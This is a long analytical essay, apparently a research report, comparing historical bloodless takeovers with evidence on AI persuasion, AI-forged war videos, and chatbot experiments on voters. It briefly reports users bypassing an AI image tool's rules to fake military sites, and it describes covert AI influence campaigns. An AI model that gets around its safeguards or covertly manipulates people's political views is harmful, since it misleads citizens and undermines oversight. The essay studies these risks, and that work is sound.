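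In *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026), the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group that tracks the front, counted at least 35 suspected altered videos between June and August. Detection software flagged at least 10 as altered with high confidence. Bloggers usually match a video to a map to confirm where it was filmed, but that check failed here because the village was real. Viewers had to look for errors in the soldiers instead, such as one near Bilyi Kolodyaz who was much too tall and then vanished.

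### Who acted on the Russian forgeries

On 3 July 2026 President Putin and his commanders exaggerated Russian gains in the town of Kostyantynivka. At least four suspect videos from the town, which appeared that day and the next, supported their claim. On 4 July Putin stressed the claimed capture of the town in a call with Trump, according to Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov. Putin wanted Trump to believe that Ukraine was losing. There is no evidence that the call or the videos changed American policy.

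Some of the deception may have fooled Russia's own leaders. In mid-October commanders told Putin they had taken the town of Dobropillia, and the defence ministry released a video of soldiers waving flags there. In one shot the flag abruptly switched sides on its pole. The Financial Times reported that Ukraine still held positions in the town almost three weeks later (summarised at length in Știrile ProTV's *Victorii false ale Rusiei*). One person who knows Putin's thinking told the newspaper that officers pass such claims upwards, and that the next orders are based on the belief that troops hold ground they have already lost (The Daily Beast's *Putin Humiliated as His Troops Are Caught Faking Victories*).

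Stalin had a similar problem in 1939, when Tuominen's false reports encouraged him to expect support in Finland. Tuominen did this with only a letter, so the danger predates AI. Video may make an exaggeration harder for a superior to question, but the evidence that these videos misled Putin comes from unnamed sources. Putin also had reasons to repeat the claims even if he doubted them. In September he said that Russia had taken 6,500 square kilometres since January. Analysts cited by the Financial Times estimated the gain at no more than 1,500, and the Institute for the Study of War estimated a net gain of 119 to October (UNN's *Russian generals have begun showing Putin fake victories in Ukraine*).

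The Russian army does not seem to have organised the forgeries centrally. The Institute for the Study of War thinks that individual units made or spread them, sometimes to hide missed deadlines. A Russian source claimed that the commander of the northern forces dismissed a regimental and a battalion commander after the Bilyi Kolodyaz video, which suggests that he disapproved of it. In December 2025 the Ukrainian monitoring group DeepState accused a Ukrainian unit of a similar forgery, saying it had used AI to support a claim that it had troops in Pokrovsk.

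### Satellites and telephones

Governments can check claims of military strength far more easily than they could in 1961. Planet Labs, an American company with more than 200 satellites, can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day. Airbus sells a single high-resolution image for a few hundred dollars. Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) describes how reporters used such images to test American, Iranian and Israeli claims during the Iran war. A state that claimed hundreds of missile sites it did not have could hardly keep up the bluff for four years today.

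But satellite companies depend on governments. In March 2026 Planet Labs delayed releasing its pictures of the Gulf, first by four days and then by fourteen. On 4 April it said it would withhold them indefinitely at the US government's request (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). Journalists turned to European satellites and, for damage to American bases, to images that Iran had released. The Washington Post compared the Iranian images with older pictures and concluded they were genuine. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, said independent checks matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike. Unlike a large state with its own satellites, a small state that buys its pictures might have none in those hours.

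Some governments have had less time than that. The Danish government decided in under two hours in 1940, and Hácha had less than three between meeting Hitler and signing. A forgery could affect a decision made that fast even if it were exposed the next morning. But both governments faced real German troops, so a forgery would have added to an already overwhelming threat.

Satellites are better at finding tanks and damaged buildings than at showing whose soldiers hold a village. Forgers can also alter satellite images. According to the Institute for the Study of War, users have bypassed a Google tool's rules to make fake images of military sites.

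Easy forgery can also make genuine threats less credible. Tuquero reports that after Iran's embassy in Austria posted an AI-made picture about a strike on an Iranian school, some people dismissed a real photograph of the burial site for the strike's victims as a fake. A government that sees many faked columns of tanks may doubt a real one. The state making the threat would then need to show its force in ways the target can check itself, perhaps by moving troops to where the target's border guards can see them.

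A direct phone line between rival leaders helps most when a third party has forged the threat. If a fake video showed one president announcing an attack, he could call his rival to deny it, and the rival could check the denial against his radar. The line helps less when one of the leaders is bluffing, because he can repeat the bluff over the phone, as Putin did about Kostyantynivka. The other leader then gains more from a line to his own officers, such as the general who told Trump that the carrier was not on fire.

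## What the cases show when compared

Bluffs worked best when some real force was nearby. The table below compares the earlier takeovers and adds several short cases, including Hawaii in 1893 as a check outside the Soviet sphere. "Local movement" means people in the country who worked for the foreign power's side. "Opposing force" includes the troops of rival powers.

| Case | Coercive backing | Local movement | Opposing force | Outcome |
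|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii, 1893 | 162 American sailors and marines; a local militia | A small group of white businessmen and lawyers | Several hundred royal guards and police | Monarchy overthrown; annexed in 1898 |
| Austria, 1938 | German army at the border | Large Nazi movement | Army under orders not to resist | Annexed |
| Czech lands, 1939 | German army moving in | Slovak separatists, few Czech Nazis | Army that had lost its fortifications | Occupied with the president's signature |
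| Estonia, 1939 | Soviet army at the border | About 150 communists | Army not mobilised | Accepted Soviet bases |
| Finland, 1939–40 | Soviet invasion, halted before the main towns | Communists, most of them loyal to Finland | Mobilised army | Puppet government failed; territory lost |
| Denmark, 1940 | German troops in the capital | Nazis with 1.8 per cent of the vote | Small army, taken by surprise | Government yielded |
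| Norway, 1940 | German troops in the capital | Quisling's party, also about 1.8 per cent | Norwegian and Allied troops | Coup failed in six days; puppet government in 1942 |
| Baltic states, June 1940 | Soviet garrisons and ultimatums | Tiny communist parties | Armies that did not resist | Annexed |
| Poland, Romania, Bulgaria, Hungary, 1944–48 | Soviet occupation | Mostly weak communist parties | Scattered, strongest in Poland | Communist states |
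| Iranian Azerbaijan, 1945 | Soviet occupation; party militia | New party with some real support | Iranian column, turned back | Succeeded |
| Iranian Azerbaijan, 1946 | Militia without heavy weapons | The same party | Iranian army | Collapsed |
| France, 1944–47 | Hidden arms only | About 1 million communists | Police and army; Allied troops at first | Out of office |
| Italy, 1944–48 | Hidden arms only | More than 2 million communists | Police and army; Allied troops until 1947 | Lost the election |
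| Finland, 1944–48 | Soviet-run commission, base and nearby army | Alliance with 23.5 per cent | Finnish army | Concessions, no takeover |
| Austria, 1945–55 | Soviet occupation of the east | Communists with about 5 per cent | Western garrisons; police under a Socialist | No takeover |
| Czechoslovakia, February 1948 | Communist police and militia | Communists with 38 per cent | Army kept in barracks | Succeeded |
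| Yugoslavia, 1948 | None inside the country | A few communists loyal to Moscow | Tito's army and police | Failed |
| Crimea, 2014 | Russian troops | Party with 4 per cent in 2010, but wider pro-Russian feeling | Garrison that did not fight back | Annexed |
| Eastern Ukraine, 2014–22 | Russian arms and officers, later regular units | Armed separatists | Ukrainian army and volunteers | Parts of two regions held after heavy fighting |
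| East Germany, 1953 | Soviet garrison | Ruling party that lost the streets | Mostly unarmed crowds | Party kept power |
| Poland, October 1956 | Soviet advance on Warsaw | Ruling party behind Gomułka | Internal Security Corps | Compromise |
| Hungary, 1956 | Soviet invasion | Ruling party that fell apart | Armed rebels | Puppet government installed |
| Czechoslovakia, 1968 | Soviet-led invasion | A few conservative leaders | Army kept in barracks; mass non-cooperation | Leader replaced after eight months |
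| Poland, 1981 | Polish army and police; Soviet garrisons | Weak ruling party | Solidarity, unarmed | Party state kept power |

### Was force necessary?

Every foreign power in the table that gained or kept control of a government had the backing of soldiers, police or a militia. Czechoslovakia in February 1948 fits this pattern only if local police and militia count as force.

The communist interior minister there, Václav Nosek, had been putting party members in charge of the police. On 20 February twelve ministers from other parties resigned in protest, hoping that President Edvard Beneš would reject their resignations or call an early election. But 14 of the 26 cabinet members stayed, so Klement Gottwald, the communist prime minister, kept his post. Party committees took over ministries and newspapers, and armed factory militiamen paraded in Prague. The defence minister, Ludvík Svoboda,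 kept the army in its barracks. On 25 February Beneš accepted the cabinet Gottwald had chosen.

Most accounts say that Beneš feared civil war and Soviet intervention, and Soviet troops were stationed in neighbouring countries. But the evidence for what he believed is weaker than the evidence for who controlled the police and militia, so that control is the safer explanation. Several exiled politicians wrote their recollections over the following decade, and Czechoslovakia's communist historians, according to History News Network, often ignored or misrepresented what their leaders had done. Finland's communists also had a security police that spring, but the Finnish army was on guard against them.

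In Yugoslavia and Albania the communists had their own partisan armies. Moscow got communist governments there but could not control them for long. Stalin failed to remove Tito in 1948, and Albania broke with Moscow in 1961. A foreign power that does not supply the force may lose control of the government it helped create. Gottwald's obedience to Moscow shows that this isn't a rule, although Soviet armies were stationed in neighbouring countries.

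In Hawaii a very small foreign force was enough. In January 1893 a committee in Honolulu planned to overthrow Queen Liliʻuokalani, who wanted a new constitution restoring royal powers. On 16 January the American envoy, John L. Stevens, landed sailors and marines from the cruiser *Boston*, officially to protect American lives and property. The next day the committee declared itself the government, and Stevens recognised it immediately. The landing party fired no shots. The queen had more armed men than Stevens, but she yielded in protest to "the superior force of the United States", expecting Washington to restore her.

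Two American inquiries disagreed about how much the landing mattered. James Blount, whom President Cleveland sent to Hawaii, blamed Stevens and thought the plotters could not have won without him. A Senate committee under John Morgan largely cleared Stevens and the troops. In either case, the queen could have fought the 162 men who landed, so she was surely yielding to the power of the United States behind them.

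The American troops returned to their ship by 1 April, and the new government survived. In December it refused Cleveland's request to restore the queen, and he did not use force. By contrast, Pishevari's government in Tabriz lasted seven months after its protectors left. The Hawaiian plotters had disarmed the queen's guard and built up their own forces, and the queen had no loyal army outside the islands that could return.

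### Was force sufficient?

Military force did not guarantee a takeover. The Red Army occupied eastern Austria for ten years and left it under an elected government. The Soviets invaded Finland in 1939 with a new government ready to install, but could not reach Helsinki.

A narrower claim fits the table. A takeover followed whenever the foreign army held the capital, no rival power had troops in the country and the foreign power wanted to replace the government. This covers the Baltic states, the Czech lands and Hungary in 1956. It also covers Czechoslovakia in 1968 if one allows a delay of eight months, and Norway if one allows almost two years. But the claim is useful only where documents, and not just the outcome, show what the foreign power wanted.

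Finland after 1944 shows how hard it is to establish intentions. Rieber argues that only the outcome of Stalin's treatment of Finland was exceptional, not the intent. Finland's independence is usually explained by Finnish bravery and Stalin's reluctance to offend the United States. Rieber finds these explanations too weak, because other brave peoples lost their independence and Stalin was willing to offend the United States elsewhere. If Stalin did want much the same thing in Finland as in Hungary, the absence of a Soviet occupation becomes a more likely reason for the different result, although Rieber himself stresses conditions inside Finland.

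### Did force outweigh subversion?

The size of the local movement is a poor predictor of the outcome. The Baltic communist parties were tiny, and Romania's had only about a thousand members in 1944, yet all four countries came under communist rule. The French and Italian parties were among the largest in the world, but neither took control of its country.

Changes within one country are better evidence, because much else stays the same. Tabriz in 1945 and 1946 is one example, and Austria is another. In July 1934 Austrian Nazis killed the chancellor, Engelbert Dollfuss, in his office. Austrian troops defeated the rising within days, while Mussolini moved Italian divisions to the border as a warning to Germany. In March 1938 the German army was ready to invade, and Dollfuss's successor resigned on the day he received a German ultimatum. The Nazi movement had also grown in those four years,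 and Italy had changed sides, so the German army was not the only difference. The contrast is clearer in Estonia, because the local communists had become weaker between their failed rising of 1924 and the takeover of 1940.

Prague in 1948 is the best evidence for subversion. The communists won there partly because they had spent almost three years filling the police with their own people, and partly because more than a third of voters had supported them. Austria is further evidence, since its communists might have done better if they had kept the interior ministry. But in both countries, subversion mattered largely because it could give the communists control of armed men.

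The comparison therefore supports the view that force mattered more, at least for small states in the 1930s and 1940s. It does not show that organisation and propaganda were unimportant, and it cannot show how much less force a better-organised movement would have needed.

### How far to trust the comparison

The table has only two dozen cases, and they are less independent than they look. Stalin made the main foreign decisions in about half of them, so a pattern could come from his caution or mistakes and not hold under another ruler. The table also includes only cases that historians chose to study, so it may leave out quiet campaigns that failed early and left little trace.

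The comparison also leaves out takeovers that nobody attempted. Italian communist leaders stopped the rising of July 1948 partly because they expected to lose. If parties without an army attempt a takeover only when they see a good chance, the recorded attempts make success look more likely than it would usually have been. The error could also run the other way if leaders were too timid to make attempts that could have succeeded.

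Powers also send armies where their interests are greatest. Poland lay on the invasion route to Moscow, and Stalin would have spent more money and accepted more Western anger there than in Finland even if the Red Army had been in neither country. Some of the apparent effect of soldiers in the table may therefore be due to this greater effort.

Finally, occupation can strengthen or weaken the local movement. Romania's Communist Party grew to several hundred thousand members within about two years of the Red Army's arrival, because joining it brought jobs and protection. In Austria, the communists lost votes because of how Soviet soldiers behaved.

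### Foreign intervention in elections

Larger datasets avoid some of these problems, although none covers bloodless takeovers specifically. Dov Levin (2016), in *When the Great Power Gets a Vote*, examined 938 competitive national elections between 1946 and 2000 and found 117 attempts by the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia to help one side in a foreign election. The methods included campaign money, forged documents, and public threats to cut off aid.

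Levin compared the governing party's vote with the vote predicted from economic growth, its previous result and other factors. Across the 698 elections with enough data, an intervention raised the supported side's share by about 3 percentage points. Open interventions added about 5.4 points and secret ones about 2.3, though the second figure is too uncertain to rule out no effect. Among 139 elections that were similar before the intervention, the overall estimate was 3.5 points.

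These effects could decide a close election. Levin notes that a 3-point swing from winner to loser would have changed the result of seven of the fourteen American presidential elections from 1960 onwards. These effects would not have changed the result in Italy in 1948, although Togliatti blamed his defeat on "brutal foreign intervention". If we take 5.4 points from the Christian Democrats and give them all to the communist-led Front, the Christian Democrats still win by 43.1 per cent to 36.4.

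Levin argues that a great power intervenes in a foreign election only when it has a significant local partner, and he found that it usually can't create one itself. He also found that open interventions were more effective than secret ones. Acting openly lets a great power make promises and threats that no local politician could. According to the Ralph Bunche Institute, for example, President Trump said in October 2025 that he would withhold a $20 billion aid package from Argentina if President Javier Milei's party lost. The party won, but we can't tell from one election whether the threat helped. This kind of influence depends on money and power as well as persuasion.

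The estimated average effect may not apply to hopeless candidates, because great powers tend to intervene when a race is close. The estimate for Soviet and Russian interventions alone is similar in size, but it rests on as few as 22 cases and is not statistically reliable. *Introducing PEIG 2.0* (Levin 2025) extended the data to 2014, added 37.4 per cent more cases and found no sign that the effect had changed since the Cold War. Even when an intervention succeeds, having a friendlier party in office gives the foreign power far less than control of the government.

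### Secret attempts to overthrow governments

The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke studied a more drastic method, replacing a foreign government, in *Covert Regime Change* (2018). She used American archives to collect every such attempt by the United States during the Cold War, and found 64 covert attempts and 6 overt ones. *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021), which discusses the book, reports that only 39 per cent of the covert attempts replaced the leader. The United States did best against weak democracies that were already its allies.

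Results varied considerably by method. According to O'Rourke's *The Regime Change Temptation in Venezuela*, support for foreign dissidents brought down the government in only about 10 per cent of cases, and plots to assassinate leaders repeatedly failed.

Many covert operations armed rebels or backed officers who were planning a coup, so the 39 per cent is not a success rate for persuasion. The figure is also weak evidence of lasting control. Over the next ten years, governments that the United States had installed were no less likely to get into a military dispute with it than governments it had left alone, and disputes became more likely where an attempt had failed.

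O'Rourke argues that overt operations succeed more often but cost more, so leaders choose them when success matters most. In the Dominican Republic, one of her case studies, the United States tried assassination, coups and secret election support, and in 1965 it invaded with up to 44,400 soldiers, who ensured that its preferred leader took power, according to the German broadcaster DW. Open force can also have poor long-term results. Downes (2023) studies two centuries of cases in *Catastrophic Success* and finds that regime change makes civil war more likely and does not reduce conflict between the intervening state and its target. The Soviet Union avoided some of these problems by leaving garrisons behind.

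Propaganda could sometimes make a small force look like a large one. In June 1954 fewer than 500 CIA-backed rebels invaded Guatemala, while a CIA radio station broadcast invented reports of their strength and a few aircraft bombed the capital. The rebels advanced very little, but army officers, fearing that the United States would send its own troops, refused to defend President Jacobo Árbenz, and he resigned. *International conspiracies* (2025), a University of St Andrews thesis, argues that a foreign sponsor can't create the conditions for a coup, but that its propaganda can help one succeed by convincing the army that success is inevitable. Of these cases, Guatemala came closest to a takeover by persuasion, but the officers there were still afraid of a real army, that of the United States.

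### Why subversion is hard to do alone

Maschmeyer's trade-off between speed, intensity and control helps explain the low success rate O'Rourke found. He explains the trade-off in the Modern War Institute's *The Myth of Cyberwar and the Realities of Subversion*. Agents need time to study an institution and find its weaknesses, so haste makes their work less effective. A more damaging operation needs more access, which raises the risk of discovery. Agents also never fully understand the system they are using, so it may not behave as they expect.

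His examples are hacking operations, but they show the mechanism. In 2016 Russian hackers built a program to physically damage Ukraine's power grid. They overlooked that the control systems reversed network addresses, so the commands reached nothing, and Ukrainian engineers restored the power in little more than an hour. In 2017 the NotPetya malware did enough damage to reduce Ukraine's national income, but it spread far beyond its target, and Western countries imposed sanctions on Russia. Maschmeyer (2022) adds that cyber operations become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent, and few goals are more important than control of a government.

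Much of this trade-off comes from the need for secrecy, so an occupying army eases it. Communist ministers in Hungary could appoint police chiefs openly without risking arrest. The final takeover in Prague was fast and well controlled, but only after years of preparation, which fits Maschmeyer's argument. In his book, he compares the KGB's undercover agents in Czechoslovakia around 1968 with Russian operations in Ukraine since 2014, and concludes that traditional subversion is probably still more versatile and effective than hacking.

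*A Measure Short of War* (2025), by Jill Kastner and William Wohlforth, covers subversion from classical antiquity onward. It defines subversion as any "hostile, unwanted action" within a rival's borders, according to the review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, so it need not be secret. Kastner told Harvard GSAS that such interference "has been happening forever". Library Journal notes that the book explains why states might prefer subversion to open aggression that could lead to war. Since states may choose subversion because the alternatives are worse, its frequent use is weak evidence that it can capture governments.

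Their focus on great powers also fills a gap. The book's publisher, Oxford University Press, notes that most knowledge of subversion comes from the Cold War and from large states manipulating small ones. The table above has the same bias. Great powers have stronger security services and can retaliate, so subversion would probably achieve less against them.

### What subversion added

Subversion often helped an aggressor choose when to act. Hitler used Slovakia's declaration of independence in March 1939 as the occasion to occupy the Czech lands. In Crimea, Russian soldiers seized the parliament building, and a local politician whose party had won only 4 per cent of the vote then became prime minister. He went on to call for Moscow's help.

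It also supplied legal cover. On 11 March 1938 Göring dictated by telephone a telegram for Austria's new Nazi chancellor to send, asking for German troops. The chancellor apparently never sent it, but Germany cited the request anyway. Such documents persuaded few foreign governments, but they gave officials and soldiers at home a reason to obey, and their obedience saved lives on both sides. The threat of force was usually the main reason there was no fighting, but a lawful order not to shoot made it easier for soldiers to put down their weapons.

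Above all, local allies gave the foreign power someone to govern through. In 1948 communist police and militia took over Czechoslovakia in five days with no Soviet army in the country. After the Soviet-led invasion in 1968, Moscow's few local allies could not form a government, and replacing Dubček took almost eight months.

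## How well AI persuades

AI systems can now do some of the persuading that foreign powers once left to agents and local allies. In recent experiments, AI changed people's opinions by text more than champion debaters did, but most of the change faded within months.

### Debaters and canvassers against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 paid participants recruited online. The UK government's AI Security Institute funded the work. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with a human persuader, an AI persuader or, in a control group, a chatbot that discussed a non-political topic. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. After about 14 minutes, they rated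 the proposal again.

The researchers needed the control group because people's answers can change even when nobody argues with them. Suppose average agreement rises from 50 to 62 among people who talked to the persuasive AI, and from 50 to 52 in the control group. The AI's effect is then 10 percentage points. Everyone could have moved a little, or a few people a long way, so the average doesn't show how many people changed sides. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether someone would vote for a candidate, a 10-point effect means that 10 more people in every hundred said yes.

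The 56 elite human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues and had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research time. They also had a strong incentive to persuade, with prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (percentage points) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
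| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI won mainly by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When limited to roughly human length and speed, the AI only tied with the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

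In the fourth experiment, the AI competed with 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7.

Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again in September 2026. Those who answered about the policies had had their conversations 5 to 10 months earlier. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The people who had talked to the AI about the charity did not give detectably more from a new bonus.

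### What makes a chatbot persuasive

A larger study had already found that information was important. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Telling a model to use facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

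Larger models were more persuasive, but later training, after a model's basic training, could matter more. Ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, while two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9 by having a second model choose its most promising replies. The small model was then as persuasive as one of the GPT-4o versions, so a government would not need the largest systems to run a persuasion campaign.

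One study found that a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word written message. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The first study was larger and so better at detecting small differences, but the disagreement suggests that the benefit of conversation depends on the model and the instructions its users give it.

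Comparisons with people have also varied. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots did about as well as a human advocate on video or a real campaign advertisement. Chen and colleagues used older models and based their instructions on training material for canvassers. The study of 19 models found that canvassing-style instructions worked worse than a plain request to persuade, which may explain some of the difference. More than half of the chatbot's effect remained after five weeks in the experiment by Chen and colleagues that had a follow-up, compared with 36 to 42 per cent after a month in the 19-model study.

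### Voting intentions in three countries

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots on voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Each chatbot argued for one of two leading candidates. The table shows how much more likely people were to say they would vote for a candidate after talking to a chatbot that argued for that candidate than after talking to one that argued for the rival.

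| Election | Candidate | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 |
| United States, 2024 | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada, 2025 | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland, 2025 | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

These differences combine the effects of two opposing chatbots, so they overstate what one side could gain alone. The Harris chatbot raised support for its candidate by 2.1 points from participants' answers before the conversation, and the Poilievre chatbot by 7.2. The Poilievre chatbot raised support by only 2.5 points when the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence.

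Participants had volunteered for a study, and Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that they knew the AI would try to persuade them, so they had some chance to be on their guard. David Rand, a senior author, told AFP that about a third of the effect in the United States remained after a month, and that voting intentions "aren't the same as actual votes" (Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters*, 2025).

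### From one conversation to a whole country

A persuasive chatbot has no effect on people who never talk to it. If everyone else's opinion stays the same,

national shift = share of people reached × average shift among them.

The share of people who reply can be very small. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), more than 3 million campaign texts led to over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 per cent. These figures are the texting firm's own. The rate is per message, so the share of people who replied could be higher.

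People also use ordinary chatbots every week, and a company or government that controlled one could make it argue covertly. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this on 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject arose naturally. Their support for the policy shifted by about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no measure. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21 points, but people can refuse to have one. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. The covert effect may have been small partly because people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, so a covert campaign on a subject they raised every day might shift views more.

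The table shows three cases. The 1.2 per cent share comes from the texting campaign, and the 1-point shift comes from Kalla's experiment. The other shares and shifts are hypothetical.

| Method | Share reached | Shift among them | National shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts inviting people to talk to a chatbot | 1.2% | 10 points | 0.12 points |
| A popular chatbot that argues covertly | 50% | 1 point | 0.5 points |
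| Open conversations with nearly a third of voters | 30% | 10 points | 3 points |

In a country with 10 million voters, the texts would win about 12,000 votes, which could decide only a very close election. The third method would match the average effect that Levin found for American and Soviet or Russian interventions in foreign elections. But at a rate of 35,000 conversations per 3 million texts, a campaign would have to send about 257 million texts to talk to 3 million voters, even if every conversation was with a different voter. If 40 per cent of the effect lasted a month, a campaign that finished a month before the vote would keep only 1.2 of its 3 points.

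Cost may not be the main obstacle. Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter by chatbot would cost $48 to $74, including getting people to take part, compared with $100 by ordinary campaign methods. But they thought the ordinary methods were much easier to expand.

### Opinions, petitions and disloyalty

A takeover depends on people doing things that could lose them their jobs or put them in prison. In Prague in 1948, policemen had to follow their party and the army had to stay in its barracks. None of these experiments measured whether an AI could get people to take such risks. They did not test whether it could get an officer to disobey orders, a minister to resign or the police to stand aside.

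The closest evidence is about petitions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, with their names and email addresses. Talking with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. These effects are large, but signing a petition takes only a minute and carries little risk.

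Success at changing people's opinions was also a poor predictor of success at changing their behavior. In the first petition experiment, the combinations of model and conversation type that shifted opinions most were no better than the others at getting signatures (correlation 0.05). Giving information about the issue was among the best methods for changing opinions, but it was the worst of eight for getting signatures. We therefore cannot infer from the debating results how well an AI would recruit a mutineer.

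Opinions changed most among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures rose most among people who already did. This could matter for takeovers, because plotters usually need to get sympathisers to act more than they need to win over opponents. A chatbot might have settled the doubts of the young Finnish communists who considered fighting for Kuusinen, but it could not have given them weapons.

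Average effects also predict individual responses poorly. A coup can depend on one commander, who can check a chatbot's claims with colleagues who know what the other units are doing. But plotters don't have to reach a third of the country if the right twenty people will talk to their system.

### Influence campaigns and real elections

In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert campaigns, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that used its models for tasks such as writing comments and translating articles. It found no sign that AI had greatly enlarged their audiences. But OpenAI could see only the use of its own models, and it had an interest in reporting that the harm was small. Campaigns may also have changed since then. Hackenburg and colleagues write in their study of debaters that covert operations now reportedly use AI to hold two-way conversations with the public,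 citing sources that include a September 2026 report by the AI company Anthropic.

Călin Georgescu, a nationalist sympathetic to Russia, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024, with about 23 per cent of the vote. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, after the president released intelligence files describing a coordinated TikTok campaign for Georgescu. The files described networks of accounts and paid influencers, which can work without AI, and did not show how many votes the campaign won. Many Romanians were also angry at the established parties. The authorities barred Georgescu from the new election, which the pro-European Nicușor Dan won in May 2025.

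In September 2025, Moldova's governing pro-European party won just over half the vote and kept its parliamentary majority, despite what the authorities described as a large Russian campaign of vote-buying and disinformation. Some people working for the campaign used AI to write posts. Nobody can say how many votes the posts changed, because there was no comparison group and because money and Moldova's existing divisions over Russia could have affected the same voters.

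The American midterm elections of November 2026 were a larger test of AI advertising. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*, campaigns spent more than $187 million promoting nearly 300 advertisements made with AI, up from about $50,000 in 2024. Republicans sponsored most of them, but the Democrats won easily. James Talarico won in Texas despite a fake video that showed him defacing a Bible. American intelligence agencies found that Russia, Iran and others had tried to influence voters, but these efforts appeared minimal. The research firm Graphika found that three groups of X accounts linked to China attracted attention mostly from within their own circles.

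In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli concludes that success in experiments does not carry over to the real world, because no effects are visible there. The midterms are only weak support for this, because advertisements with fake images are quite different from the long conversations that worked in experiments. The Republicans might also have lost by more without the advertisements. A successful covert campaign would also be hard to detect. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told CNA that some attempts may become known much later and that their targets have reasons to keep quiet.

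### What could limit AI persuasion

Knowing that an AI wrote an argument does not seem to make people much less likely to be persuaded by it. When researchers showed AI-written policy arguments to 1,601 Americans, support for the policies shifted by nearly 10 points whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author, according to Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work*. More than 90 per cent of those who saw a label believed it.

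People may care more about a chatbot's purpose than about whether it is an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on 60 British policy issues, chosen because AI had been persuasive on them before. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect on every issue, by an estimated 2 points or more, while a plain AI label did little. Learning that a hostile government ran the chatbot would probably reduce the effect further. A foreign power would therefore have reason to hide its role or work through a local party that people already trusted.

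Participants rarely noticed when a persuasive AI was inaccurate. In the study of debaters, those who heard more false claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up. In the 19-model study, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time when told to use information, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, worry that chatbots make more errors when they argue for right-wing positions. However, AI's persuasiveness doesn't appear to come from falsehoods. In the 19-model study, telling a model to invent information made it less accurate but not significantly more persuasive.

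False claims may hurt the campaign that makes them more in real life than in these experiments, because journalists and opponents can expose them. Most of the experiments also let one side speak without a reply. A voter who talked to both the Harris chatbot and the Trump chatbot might end up with roughly the views he started with. An army that had closed the newspapers and blocked the opposition's websites could keep voters from hearing the other side, but the takeover would still depend partly on force.

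Governments under attack can use the same systems to answer rumours, and they can prepare their citizens. According to *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), even a small amount of instruction helps. But defenders may not have equal access to the best models. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies that build persuasive AI could decide which positions it will argue for. A small country that relied on a foreign company's model might be unable to use it to argue its own case.

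## Could AI persuasion replace military force?

AI systems have changed opinions, voting intentions and donations in experiments, but nobody has tested them on a cabinet facing an ultimatum. A third view, besides substitution and reduction, is that little would change because defenders would adapt and rival messages would compete.

### Who holds each position

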